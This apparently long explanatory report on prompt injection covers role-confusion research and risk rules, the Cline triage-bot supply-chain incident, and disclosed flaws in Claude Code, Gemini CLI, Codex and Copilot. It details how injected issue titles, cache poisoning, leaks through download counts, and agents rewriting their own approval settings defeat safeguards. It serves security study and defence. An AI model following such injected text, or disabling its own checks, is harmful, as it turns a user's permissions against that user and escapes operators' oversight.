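# Prompt injection: malicious code, bypassed content filters and leaked data

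## What prompt injection is and how it does harm

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The operator is whoever built the application around the model. The text can be anywhere the model will read it, such as a chat message, a web page, an email or a comment in program code. The damage depends on what the application can do. A translation tool that follows injected instructions produces only a bad translation. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending a message or running a command. If it follows injected instructions, it can send an attacker the contents of a mailbox or run the attacker's program on an employee's laptop.

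People have known about the weakness since 2022, but nobody has removed it. It still heads the 2026 list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, traced the problem to how models take in text. Models receive all text as a single sequence, and no reliable mechanism separates the operator's words from the user's, or from a document the agent has just fetched.

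### One sequence for everything

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the computation. So an application has to put everything the model should use into one sequence.

Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The application starts the model's input with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, which tools it has and how to format requests for them. The user's request comes next. The model then requests the tool that fetches mail. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the messages to the same input, including whatever their senders wrote. The model computes the next token from all of this text.

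Applications use markers called role tags to show where the operator's text, the user's text and a tool's output each begin. Developers train models to rank the operator above the user and to treat tool output as information, not as commands. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and training only makes the model tend to follow this ranking. No separate mechanism checks a sentence's tag before the sentence influences the output.

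*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows that how a passage sounds can outweigh its role tag in a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from that activity alone, which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the trace of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the whole conversation was wrapped in the tag for user text, the probability was still 85%, with only 2% for "user".

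That case study used one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. The measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues took the measurement before the model had produced any of its answer, so it is unlikely to be a by-product of the attack having worked.

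### The name, and what it covers

*Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) recounts that the security company Preamble found that OpenAI's GPT-3 was vulnerable to prompt injection and reported this privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same order of events and names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported it. The flaw became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to write something else instead, which GPT-3 followed. Adding a warning that the passage might contain tricks did not help.

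The software developer Simon Willison named the attack a day later. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that businesses were already building products by adding a customer's text to a prewritten prompt, so this seemingly trivial trick was a security hole in all of them. Within days a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and strangers were soon controlling what it said.

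Those strangers used direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the application themselves. In indirect prompt injection, the victim is the person using the application. The attacker, who may never use it, places the text in material the model reads while working, such as an email, web page or code file.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced that idea and tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock applications they had built around GPT-4 with search, email and memory. For Bing Chat, they put instructions hidden from human readers into a web page, then opened the page with the browser's chat sidebar switched on. The instructions gave the chatbot only the goal of getting the user's real name, and it tried to coax the user into revealing it. In one session, with a tester posing as a journalist,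 it asked about work and pen names, then used the answers to push a link. In a mock email client, a poisoned message caused the model to look up the address book and forward the message to the assistants of everyone listed, spreading it like a computer worm.

The result for code completion was weaker, since the injection worked in small examples but lost much of its effect inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues reported demonstrations without success rates, and the mock mailboxes held prepared content. However, they built the mock applications before such products had launched, and the paper's list of targets (mail assistants, spam detection, coding tools) remains relevant.

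A jailbreak is different from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. It is a prompt, usually written by the user, meant to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained about the confusion in a post, and *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his test that there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. For example, a user who talks a chatbot into giving a drug recipe is jailbreaking it. An attacker would be using prompt injection if they hid an instruction in a web page so that a stranger's assistant forwards the stranger's mail. Training a model to decline dangerous subjects does little to prevent such an attack, because forwarding mail is part of the assistant's job and the injected instruction need not ask for anything a model would normally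 refuse.

The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection is not always clear. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection when the user's text is made to look as if it came from a source with more authority. Jailbreak text can also reach a model indirectly, through content it retrieves. At the time of the 2023 tests, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that it complied with one placed in a web page.

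### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a flaw that was common in websites for years and that also makes software treat data as instructions. A site that looks up customers by name sends its database a query in the language SQL. If the site's code inserts whatever a visitor types straight into the query, the visitor can enter text that ends the name early and adds a command, which the database then executes.

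Databases have a reliable defence against SQL injection, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database engine can compare or store that value but never treats it as part of the command, whatever the text contains.

In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 that accepted them separately, but injection through the data input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to his post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on the architectures of the time.

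*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two has become dangerous. Security staff who know SQL injection assume that prompt injection must have a similar cure. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, but in a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Even if an interface has separate inputs, the model has no command stage that the data could be kept out of.

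Developers mark outside text as data, run detectors over it, and train models to give priority to instructions from the right source. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but says it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated. The measures don't provide the guarantee of a parameterised query, which covers every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Training can only be assessed by its success rate against attacks that people have tried.

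That rate can now be very low. In August, Willison (2026) discussed a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which the company's newest models, with an automatic safety mode running, resisted every injection the testers tried. He said he would love to believe the problem was solved for users of Anthropic's coding tool, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack, through a malicious software package, that he could not see the safety mode stopping.

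### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as an attack on a confused deputy rather than as a kind of code injection. The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 piece about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler collected statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

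The customer had no right to use that file and never broke into anything. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its customer, with no way to keep the two separate or to show which one it was using for a given request. Hardy's solution was to combine a file's name with the permission to write to it. Customers could then give the compiler only files they already had the right to use, and the compiler would have to specify its own statistics file explicitly.

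An email assistant is in the compiler's position. It has its user's permissions, and it reads emails from people who don't have them. A tool call looks the same whether the user's request or a sentence in a stranger's email prompted it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy could repair the compiler, but a model mixes its sources as it reads. A pessimistic way to estimate the damage is therefore to ask what would happen if the attacker controlled the assistant's tools directly.

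These attacks are hard to spot. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, notes that the harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take.

### One assistant, three kinds of harm

Suppose a purchasing manager at a small manufacturer has an AI assistant that reads her mail, searches the company's shared files, sends replies, and runs short scripts to turn suppliers' price lists into spreadsheets. It also decides which incoming messages reach her inbox and which go to quarantine. An attacker who knows her email address can try for three results. For each, it helps to ask where the attacker's text got in, whose authority it used, and where the damage happened.

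The attacker might want to run code. To do this, they hide instructions in a price list attached to an ordinary enquiry. When the manager asks for a spreadsheet, the assistant reads the attachment and the model writes a script that follows those instructions. The script is only text until the application passes it to the tool that runs scripts. That tool works under the manager's account, so the script runs with her permissions and can harm her computer and anything it can reach. Security engineers call this remote code execution, which means that an outsider can run code of their choosing on someone else's machine.

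Two controls can block an attack, if the operator has installed them. An approval step requires a person to agree before the agent acts. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. Both can fail. Poireault reported that Fogel told the June 2026 conference about attacks made easier by a list of pre-approved commands, which already included the ones the attacker needed, and about agents whose own output changed the limits of their sandbox.

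Or the attacker might only want a fraudulent invoice to get through. The assistant acts here as a content filter, a check that blocks or flags material entering a system. The entry point is the message under inspection, which carries a passage addressed to the filter. The authority is the power to pass or quarantine mail. The harm occurs later, when the manager pays the invoice, which she trusts because it reached her inbox. The attack changes one word of the assistant's output, without running a program or taking a secret out of the company. David C's example works the same way. A job applicant hides a line in a CV, and the model that scores applicants recommends an interview.

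Filters are especially hard to protect because they have to read hostile text. An operator can keep strangers' messages away from the script tool, but not from the spam check. A second model that inspects the first one's work must read the same text or its effects, and as early as 2022 Willison passed on an example of an injection that contained instructions for the inspecting model too.

The attacker might instead want the company's price negotiations. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical bot in this situation, where the text of a spam message causes the bot to gather private mail and send it to the attacker with its own send function. In the manager's case, the entry point is again an email, and the authority is her right to read the mailbox and the shared files, together with the assistant's right to send. The harm occurs outside the company, on a machine the attacker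 controls, so cleaning up the laptop cannot undo it. This transfer of private data to someone with no right to it is called exfiltration. It does not require a send function, as Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, because any web request, including one that loads a picture, can carry the stolen text in the requested address.

### The lethal trifecta and its limits

That 2025 post supplied the best-known rule for spotting systems at risk of exfiltration, Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any material in the model's input that an outsider could have written or altered. A system with all three is open to theft. The purchasing assistant qualifies because its mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send messages. Removing any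 one of the three prevents this particular theft. An assistant that reads only public documents has nothing worth stealing, one that reads only text from trusted colleagues never receives the attacker's instructions, and one that can't communicate externally can't send the attacker any data even if it follows those instructions.

The rule is useful because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. It also describes what vendors tend to repair. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and several of Microsoft's and Google's assistants. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the stolen data took out. After such a fix, the model may still follow injected text as readily as before.

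The trifecta is a rule about data theft, so it does not cover the invoice attack. The filter in that attack reads one message and returns a verdict, which requires no private data and no outside connection. The rule does not cover code execution either, which requires only untrusted content and a tool that runs scripts. An operator who gives an assistant no mailbox access and no send function may wrongly think it is safe, because a script running without a sandbox on the manager's laptop can open her files and make its own network connections, which restores the two missing properties.

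Willison (2025) acknowledged that November, in his blog series *Prompt injection*, that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration", and he welcomed Meta's attempt to close the gap. Meta's rule widens the first property to include sensitive systems as well as private data, and the third to "change state or communicate externally", where changing state covers any action that alters something. An agent may have at most two of the three properties within one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it.

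Willison then found a flaw in the new rule too. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state "safe", and he objected that this pair can do harm without any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at the company, replied that an agent in that category should be able to change only things that do not matter, for instance inside a tight sandbox. That answers the objection in principle, but safety then depends on the sandbox and on someone's judgement of which systems matter. In June 2026, Fogel concluded that both rules help limit damage but neither is a complete defence, because researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

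## Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised software release

In December 2025 a real software project, Cline, set up an agent with much the same exposure as the invented purchasing assistant. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers add to editors such as Visual Studio Code or run from a command line. The company behind it, also called Cline, develops it in public on GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. On 21 December the company began using an AI model to sort the bug reports that strangers file there. On 17 February 2026 an unauthorised person used one of Cline's publishing credentials to release a version of the program that the company had not made.

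Most of what the public knows about the eight weeks in between comes from two first-hand accounts. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, wrote *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), and Cline published its own *Post-mortem* (2026). The accounts agree on how the attack could work, but neither establishes how the thief actually got the credential.

### A triage bot that could run commands

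Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project. An issue is a post with a title and a description, usually reporting a bug or requesting a feature. Sorting issues, or triage, takes up maintainers' time, so Cline gave the work to an automated build workflow. This is a job that GitHub runs on a temporary machine when something happens in a project, such as a new issue or release.

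Whenever someone opened an issue, Cline's job started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through Anthropic's ready-made GitHub component. By default, the component runs only for people with permission to change the project's code. Cline turned that restriction off because a triage bot needs to respond to issues from strangers. It also let the agent write files, fetch web pages and run commands. The job pasted each issue's title directly into the model's prompt, the practice that Willison had warned about in 2022.

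So a stranger could put an instruction in the title. Khan tried this on his own copy of the project, leaving the workflow almost unchanged. His title looked like a routine technical notice and asked the agent to install a software package. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. A package can contain scripts that run during installation, and an attacker would put the harmful code there, where the model would never see it. If a safeguard had told the model to look out for dangerous commands, the model would have had only an ordinary installation command to check, of a kind developers run many times a week.

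The attack did not require anyone at Cline to open the issue. Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because the victim does not have to deliberately interact with the attacker's material. Cline later conceded that its setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A shell is a program that runs typed commands.

### The shared cache

Cline had carefully limited the job's formal permissions, so it could read the project's code and edit issues but couldn't change the code. The only secret it could directly access was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Someone reviewing those permissions would probably have concluded that an attacker could do no worse than vandalise some issues and run up a bill.

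The review would have missed the cache, where GitHub lets a project store copies of third-party packages for its build jobs to reuse. Any job that runs on the project's main branch can read from this cache and write to it, even if the job has nothing to do with caching. Another Cline job built and published a test version every night using packages from the cache. If the triage job stored an altered package there, the nightly job would run the attacker's code a few hours later.

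Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one takes a permission that the triage job lacked. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds its size limit. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until the genuine packages were removed, then store altered ones under the same labels. GitHub used to remove old entries once every 24 hours. On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its triage bot, GitHub began removing them as soon as the cache passed the limit. Khan explains that this made the attack much easier, because a single run of the triage job now gave an attacker enough time to complete every step. He had already released an open-source tool that demonstrated such attacks.

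Like Hardy's compiler, the triage job had access to files it had no reason to change. It had that access only because of where it ran, not because anyone had decided that a bot for answering bug reports should have it.

### Why test credentials could publish real releases

The nightly job held three publishing tokens, which are strings of characters that work like passwords for software. One was for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code extension store, one was for OpenVSX, a separate extension store, and one was for npm, the registry through which Cline distributes its command-line version.

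These tokens were meant for test releases. The job that published production releases, the ones ordinary users install, didn't load anything from the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each run. In theory, an attacker who took over the nightly job could only have published a malicious test version.

But this division did not apply to the publishing tokens. Both extension stores issue tokens that cover everything a publisher offers, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. On npm, a developer can restrict a token to a single package, but Cline released its nightly and production command-line versions as the same package. Anyone who held the nightly tokens could therefore publish a production release from any computer, without running the production job or passing its approval step.

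Khan was most worried about Cline's editor extension. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs of it, and many developers let their editors update extensions automatically. An extension runs with all its user's permissions, often on a machine that holds source code and credentials for other systems. Nobody released a malicious version of the extension, but for seven weeks any attacker willing to try could have done so once the next nightly build ran.

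### Five weeks of silence and the wrong token

Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. On 9 February he published his findings, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the triage job and started replacing its credentials. The company later told him that its slow response had been unacceptable.

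While replacing the credentials, Cline revoked its tokens for the two extension stores, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on an npm page that lists an organisation's tokens. It showed no active tokens, but the page did not list tokens of the exposed one's type.

On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have credentials for Cline's npm and OpenVSX accounts that still worked. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything and that an audit of every release since 21 December had found nothing unauthorised. The audit's finding was correct, but Cline had not revoked all the tokens.

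At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. StepSecurity, a security company that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes later, based on the time given in its report (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. It deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later and also revoked the right token. The bad version had been current for about eight hours, and users had downloaded it about 4,000 times. Deprecating a package only attaches a warning to it, and the file was still available when the security company Endor Labs wrote *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*.

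### What is established and what is inferred

Cline compared the release file by file with version 2.2.3 and found that the program itself was identical. Whoever published the release had changed the version number and added one script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline says that OpenClaw posed no security risk and that nobody accessed user data. The extensions for Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors were not affected. Endor Labs also judged the overall impact low.

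This is mainly because the publisher showed restraint. The same script could have installed any other software, and it ran on the computers of people who had only asked for an update.

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the token left Cline or identified who used it, but three things suggest that it left through the triage bot. The bot gave strangers a route to this token. Cline's nightly release job failed several times between 31 January and 3 February, in a way that legitimate jobs very rarely do and that matches a trace left by Khan's own tool. Finally, the anonymous email came a week before the release.

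The failed jobs are the best evidence, but they show only that someone had tampered with the cache, not how that person got in. Khan calls the triage bot the most obvious route but says the actual one is unclear. He also only presumes that the person who published the release had exploited the flaw he found. The email is weaker evidence because, by Cline's account, the OpenVSX token had stopped working the day before the sender claimed it was valid. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done with an issue title, then goes straight to a third party using the token.

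Other accounts soon left out these reservations. Two days after the release, Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported as fact that an unknown actor had exploited the same flaw. That is the most likely explanation, and the case is often cited as proof that injected text led to a compromised release. The public evidence falls slightly short of that. It shows that there was a working route for injection, that someone tampered with the system at the far end of that route, and that someone misused a credential the route led to.

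### Which links the repairs cut

Cline removed the triage job, so strangers' text no longer reaches an agent that can run commands. The company says any future bot will be read-only and have no shell. Khan had proposed a milder fix that kept the bot but limited it to reading files and using the few GitHub functions needed for triage. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires. An attacker could still have fooled such a bot, perhaps into mislabelling an issue, but could not have made it run a program.

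Cline also stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, which makes builds slightly slower. This cuts the connection between the triage job and the release job, even if prompt injection remains unsolved. If an attacker takes over another job by a different method, the release job still won't load anything they leave in the cache.

Revoking the tokens made the stolen one useless, eight days later than Cline had thought, but did not close any route of attack. The company now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working, instead of trusting a management page.

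Cline now publishes to npm only through a system in which GitHub verifies the running job, so there is no long-lived token to steal and use later from somewhere else. Each release also carries a signed record of the source code and the job that produced it. Endor Labs noticed that Cline already had a trusted publishing process before the incident, and that the attacker had apparently bypassed it with an old token. The safer process didn't help because publishing with a token still worked. Trusted publishing also wouldn't stop an attacker whose code was running inside the release job, so the repair to the cache still matters.

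Khan also recommended publishing test versions under separate identities and package names, so that a test token could never release a production version. Cline's list of repairs doesn't include this, although the company says it is reviewing all the credentials its automation uses.

Cline also promised a formal process for handling security reports, with deadlines. This may have been the most valuable change, because Cline received Khan's report 30 days before the first suspicious failure in the nightly job and, when it finally acted on the report, removed the triage bot in half an hour.

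### The same setting in Anthropic's own projects

Cline's configuration wasn't unusual. The security company Aikido had already published a description of the pattern, which it called PromptPwnd, and BeyondMachines reported that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Khan pointed out that any attacker could have read about the pattern.

Anthropic had made similar choices. In January 2026, while Khan was waiting for Cline to answer, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, was reporting flaws in the GitHub component itself. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) writes that Anthropic warned in its documentation that letting anyone trigger the agent was risky, and advised allowing it only in jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But Anthropic's official example of a triage job used that setting, and many projects copied the example. A triage job in Claude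 Code's public code repository used the same setting.

RyotaK argues that even the recommended use was unsafe. The job needs a key to Anthropic's service, which is worth stealing, and the component posted a summary of each run on a public page, where an attacker could collect whatever the agent had leaked. An attacker who obtained permission to edit issues could also alter one that a trusted maintainer had just written, before a second, more privileged agent read it. That agent would then treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's.

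Projects that kept the restriction to trusted people were still vulnerable, because the component checked whether a person who triggered it could change the code but let every automated account through unchecked. Anyone can create such an account and use it to open issues on any public project. An instruction injected through an issue could expose credentials that Anthropic's servers would exchange for write access to the whole project. Anthropic also ran the component on the component's own repository, so an attacker could have altered its code there and reached every project that relied on it.

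Anthropic fixed the check on automated accounts within four days. The remaining fixes came in several rounds from February to April. The company turned off the public summaries by default, made the agent ignore issues edited after the job began, and stopped passing secrets to the programs that the agent starts. RyotaK says version 1.0.94 of the component contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. RyotaK says that attackers exploited variants of the misconfiguration before the article appeared in June, and lists Cline as an example.

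By the time the article appeared, RyotaK had reported around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. RyotaK advised projects not to open the agent to strangers at all. That same month, Microsoft (2026) reported another way the component could expose secrets when it read untrusted content. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* (2026), the agent's tool for reading files lacked the sandbox that confined its tool for running commands, and Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128.

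### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that agents from three companies could leak credentials in the same way. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. Its title plays on "command and control", the term for the server through which an attacker directs machines they have taken over. Guan needed no such server because the agents received the instructions through ordinary GitHub posts and returned the stolen credentials the same way.

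Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic tool that inspects pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. It inserted each pull request's title into its prompt, placed no limits on the agent's tools, and gave the agent all the job's environment variables. Environment variables are settings passed to a running program, and build jobs commonly receive their secrets through them. An injected title made the agent look up those secrets and publish them in its review. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4, and paid Guan $100.

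Anthropic blocked only the command that Guan had used and expanded its security advice. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan replied that other commands can obtain the same information, so blocking them one at a time will never be enough. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use and refusing everything else.

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test Google's Gemini CLI Action, which runs Google's coding agent on GitHub issues. A misleading issue followed by several comments got the agent to post its own access key publicly. Google paid $1,337. Guan does not report a specific fix.

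GitHub's Copilot Agent was the hardest target because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. The first removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands, but other programs on the same machine still had them, and the agent could inspect those programs. The second scanned the agent's work for text that looked like a credential, but it missed the credentials once the agent had written them in a different encoding. The third was a firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses. GitHub had to be approved because the agent delivers its work there, and the credentials got out through GitHub.

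The attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, but the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request, because the instructions were in a part of the text that GitHub doesn't display. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After he supplied more evidence, GitHub reopened the report, paid him $500, and described the problem as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict further.

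All of these were demonstrations, and Guan doesn't report any attacks by others. By default, GitHub doesn't give a project's secrets to jobs that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of the project. The attack on Anthropic's review tool therefore threatens only projects that have changed this setting, though Guan says such projects exist. Issues opened by strangers were more dangerous than these pull requests.

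### The Black Hat findings

In August 2026 the security company Novee presented more attacks of this kind at the Black Hat conference. Its targets were the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running in their default configurations in those companies' own GitHub projects. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single malicious issue was enough to start each attack. Novee concluded that the fault lay mainly in the software around the models, which controls what an agent may run, read and remember.

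With Claude Code, a prompt injection in an issue let an attacker remotely run code on the machine running the job and, from there, obtain GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches during the disclosure process. One of the flaws, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-54316, gave attackers a way to get data out. Claude Code normally requires approval before it fetches a web page, but it made an exception for a list of sites that included all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. Hugging Face counts each file's downloads. An attacker could publish a set of files there, make the agent fetch some of them, and work out the stolen data from the download counts.

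Unlike the web requests that Willison described, these did not have to contain the stolen text, because the choice of file conveyed it. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official entry, gives this one leak, not the whole attack, a score of 6.0, or medium severity, although headlines about the talk referred to critical flaws. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. On 23 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

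Google's flaw received the maximum severity score. The April advisory, which OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces, describes two weaknesses in the agent when it ran without a person present. It automatically trusted the folder it was working in, even if the folder held code that a stranger had submitted, and loaded settings from it that could cause the attacker's code to run. It also had a mode that approved every action automatically. In this mode it ignored the operator's detailed list of allowed commands, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted all of them.

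Only the problem with the list of commands depends on prompt injection. Malicious settings work without fooling the model, because ordinary software loads them. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes the settings problem under CVE-2026-12537, adding that the attacker's code ran before the sandbox had started. The score of 10 therefore doesn't measure how well the model resisted injected text. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 7.8 under an older version of the scale.

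Google, like Cline, had an agent that sorted public issues. Pillar Security found that instructions in an issue could make the agent reveal secrets from the job it ran in, and that an attacker could use those secrets to work up to full write access to the code of Gemini CLI, which Google ships to its users. Pillar researcher Dan Lisichkin reported the problem to Google. According to SecurityWeek, at least eight other Google projects had the same vulnerable workflow.

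Google fixed both weaknesses in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of the GitHub component, and on 24 June CISA recorded no known exploitation. The fix deliberately broke existing setups by no longer treating folders as trusted until an operator marks them so. In its advisory, Google asks everyone who runs the agent unattended to review their configuration. Operators are the right people to decide which folders to trust, but they can make mistakes. Someone whose automated job has stopped working can restore it by marking the folder as trusted, without reading the advice on strangers' code.

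OpenAI's case looks most like Cline's. Its agent, Codex, ran more than once in a job that searched for duplicate issues. Coding agents look in their working folder for a file of standing instructions called AGENTS.md, and Novee found that Codex could write to that file. An attacker could therefore write an issue that made one run of the agent leave instructions for the next, much as an altered package could sit in Cline's cache until the nightly build. OpenAI separated the stages of its own job and now documents the file as an untrusted input. Underhill lists no CVE for this flaw and mentions no attacks. OpenAI's changes don't alter the jobs that other people run, and SC Media reports that Novee noted similar configurations elsewhere.

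## Copilot, Kiro and Cursor: coding tools turned against their own safeguards

Cline's triage bot ran unattended on a temporary machine. Most developers instead use coding agents inside an editor on their own computer, where they can refuse what the agent proposes. Being able to refuse should make this safer, but the computer usually also holds source code, passwords and keys to other systems. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that injected text could make several popular agents disable or bypass the protections their users relied on.

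### What stands between the agent and the computer

The basic protection is the approval step. *Agent Security*, part of the documentation for the AI code editor Cursor, describes a typical arrangement. The agent can read files, search code and edit most project files without asking, and its changes go straight to disk. By default, it needs approval to run a terminal command or use a tool from an outside service.

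To spare developers from repeatedly approving the same harmless command, these editors let them keep an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. Cursor warns that its allowlist is "not a security guarantee", because an agent may find ways around it. Kiro's *Privacy and security*, the documentation for Amazon's code editor, describes one such weakness. If a developer trusts every command that starts with certain words, Kiro does not analyse what follows them. According to Kiro's *Capability-based permissions*, version 1.0 replaced this system with separate rules for each kind of action.

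A sandbox takes a different approach, limiting the damage so that commands can run without approval.

Settings control all of these protections. Kiro and Cursor are built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and all three editors keep many settings in text files. Some of these files are inside the project folder, which lets teams share settings along with their code. But an agent that can edit the project's files can also edit those settings, unless the editor's makers have prevented it. An agent that needs permission to run a command can then first change the file that imposes the requirement. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records for much the same reason.

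The security blog Embrace The Red reported several flaws of this kind in the summer of 2025. Its post *Amp Code* describes one in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could add commands to its own allowlist and register a new server under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that supplies such tools, and a settings file lists the command that starts each one. Anyone who can edit that list can therefore choose a command for the editor to run. Sourcegraph promptly fixed the flaw.

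### GitHub Copilot: one setting for every approval

GitHub Copilot's agent had the same weakness in Visual Studio Code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an experimental setting in the editor that turned off every confirmation, including those for running commands and browsing the web. The ordinary release included this setting, and a project's settings file could switch it on. Copilot could write to that file without approval.

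The attacker could put instructions to change the setting in a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's reply. If the agent followed them, the change took effect at once, and the agent could then run any command the attacker had included. In the demonstration, chatting with Copilot about a poisoned file was enough to open the calculator on the developer's computer. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A version written in invisible characters also worked, but less reliably. Models often refused it, and the editor usually displayed a warning about the characters.

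Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, said it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in its August updates. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity score of 7.8. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's assessment that an attack required some user action, that nobody had exploited the flaw, and that exploitation was "less likely". The vulnerability database GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) shows that CISA also had no exploitation on record as of 13 August.

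That fix was incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* collects public posts about the flaw, including one from 27 November 2025 in which a researcher said he had bypassed the fix. Microsoft had already fixed the bypass under a new identifier, CVE-2025-64660.

Embrace The Red had told Microsoft about other files that were dangerous for an agent to edit, such as the one that defines a project's automatic tasks. Many developers also use more than one agent in the same project, so an attacker could make one agent loosen another's restrictions. The blog recommended requiring a person's approval before an agent changes any file.

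### Amazon Kiro: a task that waits for the next visit

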